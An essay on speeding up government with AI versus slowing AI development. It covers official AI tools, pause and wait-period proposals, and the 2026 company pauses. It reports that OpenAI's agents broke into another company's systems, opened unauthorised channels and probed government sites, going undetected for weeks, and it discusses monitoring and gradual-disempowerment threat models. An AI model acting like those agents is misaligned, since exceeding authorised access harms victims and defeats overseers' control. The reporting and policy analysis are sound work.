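A regulator that acts faster also needs faster feedback to avoid overshooting. One that closes half a gap in a year can wait up to about six months for feedback, while one that does so in four months needs it within about nine weeks. Slowing AI down avoids the need for faster feedback, but it requires restraint from companies and countries that are competing with each other.

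### Governments that already use AI

When the British government consults the public about a policy, officials can take months to read the replies. The government built a tool called Consult that uses a language model to sort replies into themes. In 2025 it sorted more than 2,000 replies to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures and produced nearly the same themes as officials working by hand. Later that year it sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. The government was testing its own tool, though, and finding common themes is easier than noticing an unusual reply that should change the policy.

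Bowling Green, Kentucky, used AI to hear from more people. Over about a month in early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents suggested some 4,000 ideas for the area's future and cast more than a million votes on them. Google software summarised the results. More than 2,000 ideas had support from over 80% of those who voted on them.

American agencies have also used AI to review regulations and planned to use it to write them. In July 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that an AI tool from the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting office, had reviewed 1,083 sections of housing regulations in under two weeks to identify rules to abolish. A housing department employee said the tool had made several errors, including misreading the law. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. The department's top lawyer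 had told staff that a rule only had to be "good enough", and the goal was to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days.

The United Arab Emirates announced in April 2025 that it would use AI to write and amend laws, which it expected to speed up lawmaking by 70%. Its rulers make federal law and its partly elected council only advises them, so it has less legislative debate to shorten than most democracies.

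Checking a report can take longer than writing it. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its A$440,000 fee for a report to the Australian government on the rules for welfare claimants. The report, which Deloitte had prepared partly with a language model, cited research that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. An academic noticed because he knew the work of the people it cited.

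Faster reading and drafting also shorten only part of the process. If a statute took five years to make, and officials spent three months of that time reading consultation replies, cutting the reading to a day would still leave a process of about four years and nine months.

In January 2026 the Pentagon directed the military to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. Enow's *The 30-Day problem* contrasts this with ordinary military purchasing, which can take years, and argues that democracies can go faster without giving up oversight. Elected representatives could set limits and let expert bodies decide within them, subject to audit. Enow also warns against envying the speed of authoritarian governments, since China's COVID-tracking apps wrongly confined millions of people who had little means of appeal.

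However, the directive speeds up the use of AI without speeding up the testing. If testers need 60 days to examine a model properly, a 30-day deadline forces the military to either use it before testing is finished or ask for an exception. More models and tighter deadlines would then put oversight further behind.

### Would a faster state need its citizens?

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection to relying on AI for speed. They argue that people influence governments and markets by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and also because governments and markets can't function without them. For more than a century, about 60% of American output has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending now makes up about 70% of output, so companies mostly sell to people who earn their money by working for companies.

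If AI does the work, money no longer goes mainly to workers, and their spending influences less of the economy. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want. This can happen without any AI system deceiving anyone or seeking power, if each company and ministry hands over a little more work because its competitors have. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this.

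They also expect losses in one area to cause losses in others. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers with AI can spend the money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more workers. Meanwhile, people stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, so employers find fewer qualified people and have another reason to use AI. In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable but make fewer and fewer decisions. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

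The argument applies directly to speeding up government. A tax office that replaces a thousand officials with AI agents may answer letters the same day, but it also loses a thousand people who could refuse an unlawful order or tell a journalist about it.

One reply is that governments already answer to people they don't need as workers. Pensioners produce little taxable output, but they vote, and few politicians dare to cut their pensions. Oil-rich countries are a harder test of this reply, because the political scientist Michael Ross has argued since 2001 that governments with oil money answer less to their citizens when they don't have to tax them. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found in 2011 that rising oil income did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a settled democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

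This is only mildly reassuring, because Norway's government still needed most of its soldiers, clerks and nurses. The oil evidence does suggest that a country should secure its elections, courts and public revenue before AI takes over much of the state's work, since they will be harder to build afterwards.

AI might also give citizens more influence. A tenant could have an AI agent read every planning notice in the city and draft objections to the bad ones. But a developer could afford thousands of agents, so even cheap AI would not give the two equal influence unless somebody limited how much each could submit.

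### The case for taking time

Political theorists were defending slow politics long before governments used language models. In a 1997 essay, "What Time Is It?", Sheldon Wolin argued that politics no longer kept pace with the economy and popular culture. He thought democratic politics needs a leisurely pace because people with different interests have to hear each other, bargain and sometimes change their minds.

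William Scheuerman applied the idea to constitutional law in *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004). The traditional separation of powers assumes that legislatures deliberate about the future, courts judge the past and executives act in the present. When more decisions have to be made quickly, power moves to the executive. AI drafting could add to this shift, because executive agencies have been using AI to write and delete rules.

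The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa argued in *Social Acceleration* (2005) that democracies need more time to reach agreement as societies become more varied and their problems more complicated, while economic and technical change leaves them less time to do so. As a result, he argued, governments that once directed change end up reacting to it.

Consult doesn't meet these objections. It lets officials finish reading overnight, but it doesn't give anyone the extra time to reconsider that Robert Kennedy thought had made the difference in the missile crisis. But much institutional delay involves no deliberation. A lawsuit may wait a year for a hearing that lasts a day, and the Twenty-seventh Amendment was forgotten for most of the two centuries it took to ratify. AI that shortened the wait for a hearing wouldn't reduce the judge's time to think.

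William Connolly, another political theorist, replied to Wolin that a faster pace can be good for democracy because it unsettles customs that powerful groups had treated as natural. Deliberation also benefits any company that can keep selling its model until the legislature decides.

Delaying AI can also lead to deaths. Bostrom responds to the claim that building superintelligence would kill everyone by arguing that everyone is already on course to die, most within a few decades, and that superintelligence might change this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

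A simple calculation shows how much a delay would have to improve safety to be worthwhile. About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. Suppose superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, which is the assumption most favorable to speed. A year's delay would then allow 62 million preventable deaths, and it would be worth it if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 62/8,200, or about 0.76 percentage points. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the threshold drops to 0.076 percentage points. This counts only people alive now and treats all deaths as equally bad.

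People who accept those terms can still disagree about whether a year would reduce the risk that much. Amodei thinks the pause campaigners wanted in 2023 made little sense, because nobody could have learned much about dangerous AI agents from the models of the time. He believes an extra year or two now would be far more useful, since current models misbehave in ways researchers can study.

### Ways to slow AI down

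Proposals to slow AI down differ in what they restrict. A pause stops training, while a computing limit reduces the size of training runs. A limit on automated research keeps AI from building better AI too quickly, and staged release delays access to a finished model.

| Measure | Who has to comply | How outsiders could check | How competition weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Every developer near the frontier | Inspectors, electricity use and chip records | Anyone who carries on can catch up or take the lead |
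| Limit on computing | Developers, data centres and chipmakers | Large data centres are hard to hide | Better methods achieve more with less computing |
| Limit on automated research | Companies whose models can do AI research | Evaluators inside the company | Secret use gives a large advantage |
| Staged release | Companies that offer models to others | Releases are public | A rival can release a similar model first |

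In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi quotes the AI safety researcher Daniel Eth, who compares pausing to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to declining to attach a rocket engine to the car. Zvi also quotes a commentator who supports a speed limit but has no idea how to measure the speed.

Computing is the easiest part of AI development to measure, but limiting it would slow AI less than one might expect. Epoch AI estimates that computing capacity grows 2.6-fold a year and that better training methods add a gain of about 2.8-fold a year. If the computing used for training grows as fast as capacity, combined growth is about sevenfold a year. Freezing capacity would leave the gain from better methods, so it would cut the number of doublings by a little under half. The reduction could be larger, because researchers also need computers to discover better methods, or smaller, if AI began to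 discover them much faster.

Limits on automated research address that last possibility. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help. AI can't do this yet, but Anthropic's engineers were already shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. The company's chief executive proposes a waiting period before a developer may use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The period would initially last 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend it, according to the proposal as reproduced in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

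Making a company wait D days to use a new model delays the next one by less than D days, because the company can continue its research with the older model. If the new model does research s times as fast as the old one, it could do the work of those D days in D/s days, so the delay is D(1 − 1/s) days.

| Speed of the new model's research compared with the old one's | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
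|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The rule is a small burden when each model is slightly better than the last, and the largest burden when progress is about to accelerate out of control. If research became so fast that training took almost no time, and each model needed its predecessor's help, a 14-day wait would still allow 26 generations a year. A wait of 60 to 90 days would allow between four and six, close to the rate at which companies replaced their leading models in 2026.

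Outsiders would find this rule hard to check, because using a model for research leaves no public trace. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators from an outside body such as METR, who would work inside the company with an employee's access, as supervisors do in some banks. The evaluators would also have to decide what counts as improving future models. A better method for filtering data, for example, might serve security work and also make the next model more capable.

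Staged release is easier to check and already happens. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let US officials test new models before launch, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). A delay before launch protects the public from the model but doesn't stop the company from using it in its own research, so the model could be building its successor while officials are still testing it.

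### Who would go first?

Most AI companies say they would slow down more if their rivals did. In June, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that Anthropic wanted AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown. The company also promised to help "build systems that a credible slowdown or pause would require" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

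Companies may need the government's help to coordinate, since agreements between rivals to produce less can violate American competition law. The AI Futures Project holds that the US government could already require companies to pace their work, with almost no preparation. One reader replied that no law allows this. A president might claim emergency powers, but the companies would then have a good case in court.

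China is the larger obstacle. Chatham House, the London think tank, argues that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to its models, and that the United States has no incentive to bind its own industry by treaty. It thinks serious international rules may come only after a crisis. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China and a few months ahead of each other. If China doesn't slow down too, a six-week delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China.

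Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a full stop partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Häggström compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and thinks the only sensible thing is to stop, whatever the other drivers do. In November 2026 this became a public argument over whether companies should stop unilaterally and raise awareness. The blogger Scott Alexander argued that they should not, and Zvi and the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin criticised his case.

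Stopping alone makes sense for a company if it is itself the main danger or if its example would persuade others to stop, but much less sense if a less careful rival would take its place within months. Still, fear of falling behind has been a poor guide in the past. Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury (2026), in *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it*, recall that steam-age industrialists said innovation had made safety rules obsolete, while boilers kept exploding into the early twentieth century.

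### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI slowed its training in August 2026, after its models broke into another company's systems during a security test. For two weeks, it stopped using reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results, on the models it was preparing to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold while smaller ones continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI also moved resources to safety. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* describes another pause, the second in three months.

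These pauses show that a leading company can stop part of its training without a law or a treaty, but also that outsiders can verify very little. Liu (2026), writing in Chinese for the business outlet Yicai, reports complaints that OpenAI alone decided when its safeguards were good enough. Some sceptics suspected that companies would start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly. OpenAI still expected to release new models soon, and by mid-November outsiders were testing a version of Astra, one of the models behind the August pause.

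OpenAI used the time partly to speed up its own oversight. Torreggiani and colleagues note that its agents first opened unauthorised channels in May, but the company noticed only in mid-July, after the victim had disclosed the breach. It now aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of spotting suspicious activity. According to Liu, this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as running the models it monitors. Using a fifth more computing to cut the delay from at least six weeks to half an hour seems worthwhile, if the monitors correctly identify suspicious activity.

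Anthropic announced its measures on 30 November. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model to improve future ones, although safety and security work may continue. It also put off the first stage of training its next model from November until at least January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the delay freed staff who helped find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Parekh adds that more than 100 other technical staff are moving to safety and security.

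The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for everyone, and The Straits Times attributes the difference to competition and investors. Häggström calculates that over six generations of models, the wait would give humanity 84 days. That is an upper limit, since the six waits would add up to 42 days if each model did research twice as fast as the last. OpenAI's agents went undetected for at least three times as long as the wait, so similar problems could easily outlast it. A better argument for the wait is that it gives Anthropic and its evaluators a chance to find out whether such a rule can work before a government has to enforce a longer one.

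### The Manchester Compact

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement on the same day. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four principles for a "Manchester Compact", which Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt while Britain chairs it in 2027. First, people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Second, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Third, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. Fourth, AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

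None of this directly limits how fast AI advances, but the first principle could have that effect. A developer would have to hold back a model if nobody could tell when it was going wrong. Britain's AI Security Institute had told Burnham, with considerable uncertainty, that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee it.

G20 agreements don't legally bind members, and this one would come late. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Burnham himself conceded the world couldn't wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every four months, it would be eight times as long by then. The G20 had also just moved in another direction. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reports that in September all its members backed an American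 approach of using existing regulators in preference to new ones.

The parts of Burnham's plan that don't have to wait may be more useful. Burnham asked the institute to publish proposed international standards before the G20 met in Miami, and offered its expertise to other countries. A country with no AI testers of its own could get advice from experienced ones in weeks, while building a similar institute would take years.

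### Limits on what comes in

An institution with no power over AI companies can still limit how much AI-assisted work it accepts. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers for each of its previous two editions. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its programme committee wrote that AI had made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them, and introduced experimental rules. Nobody may submit more than five papers. Submissions are public and name their authors, and each must include a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

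By November the conference's public list had 1,665 submissions. The cap on papers per author stops one person with a large budget for AI agents from submitting 500, but it can't guarantee a low total, since a thousand people writing alone could still submit 5,000. Nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without the rules. If the number of reviewers stayed the same, each paper would get about half as much reviewer time as before.

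The video requirement is the more interesting rule because an author has to personally spend time on every paper. AI can write the script, but a person still has to explain the argument, and experts can often tell when someone doesn't understand what they are reading aloud.

Other institutions would have trouble copying this. The cap works because the conference knows who its authors are, whereas the US Federal Communications Commission didn't know who was behind the millions of fake comments it received. A benefits office couldn't refuse a sixth appeal from somebody who had received six wrong decisions. It could require a short phone call with each appeal, but that would be harder on a claimant who is ill than on a company whose business is filing appeals.

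### Choosing between them

AI tools can make institutions much faster where most of the delay comes from reading, sorting and waiting. They can do little about the time a legislature needs to reach agreement, and if AI itself speeds up, the institutions have to speed up again. Slowing AI down helps every institution at once, including those that can't change, but only if the companies near the frontier comply, since a pause by one of them helps much less.

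If it turns out to be a mistake, a short pause in AI development is usually easier to undo than automating a ministry. A company can resume training the day after a pause ends. A government that has dismissed the people who knew how to write regulations may need years to train others, as the French state found with its neglected business associations. Long pauses are harder to reverse, because a lead over a rival may be lost for good and people may die waiting for a treatment. Publishing a model that anyone can download can't be undone.

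Neither strategy has much democratic backing so far. Anthropic chose its 14-day wait itself, calls it an experiment and can drop it. In September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page accord at the White House that President Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as formalising self-regulation. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that a month earlier the government had agreed a voluntary framework for advanced models with the large developers and kept it private, which annoyed smaller ones. Speeding up institutions does not in itself add public backing either, since a transport department can draft rules in minutes without consulting any more people about them. A legislature could give either strategy more democratic backing by voting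 on how long companies must wait and on which decisions officials may leave to AI.

Speeding up institutions and slowing down AI work best together when somebody uses the time gained to check the model. If testers need 80 days to examine it, a 14-day wait ends before they have done a fifth of the work, and a 90-day wait leaves ten days to decide what to do. If better tools and more staff cut the examination to 30 days, a 40-day wait would leave the same ten days. Developers would then have a reason to want a fast, well-funded regulator, because each day it saved would shorten their wait by a day.
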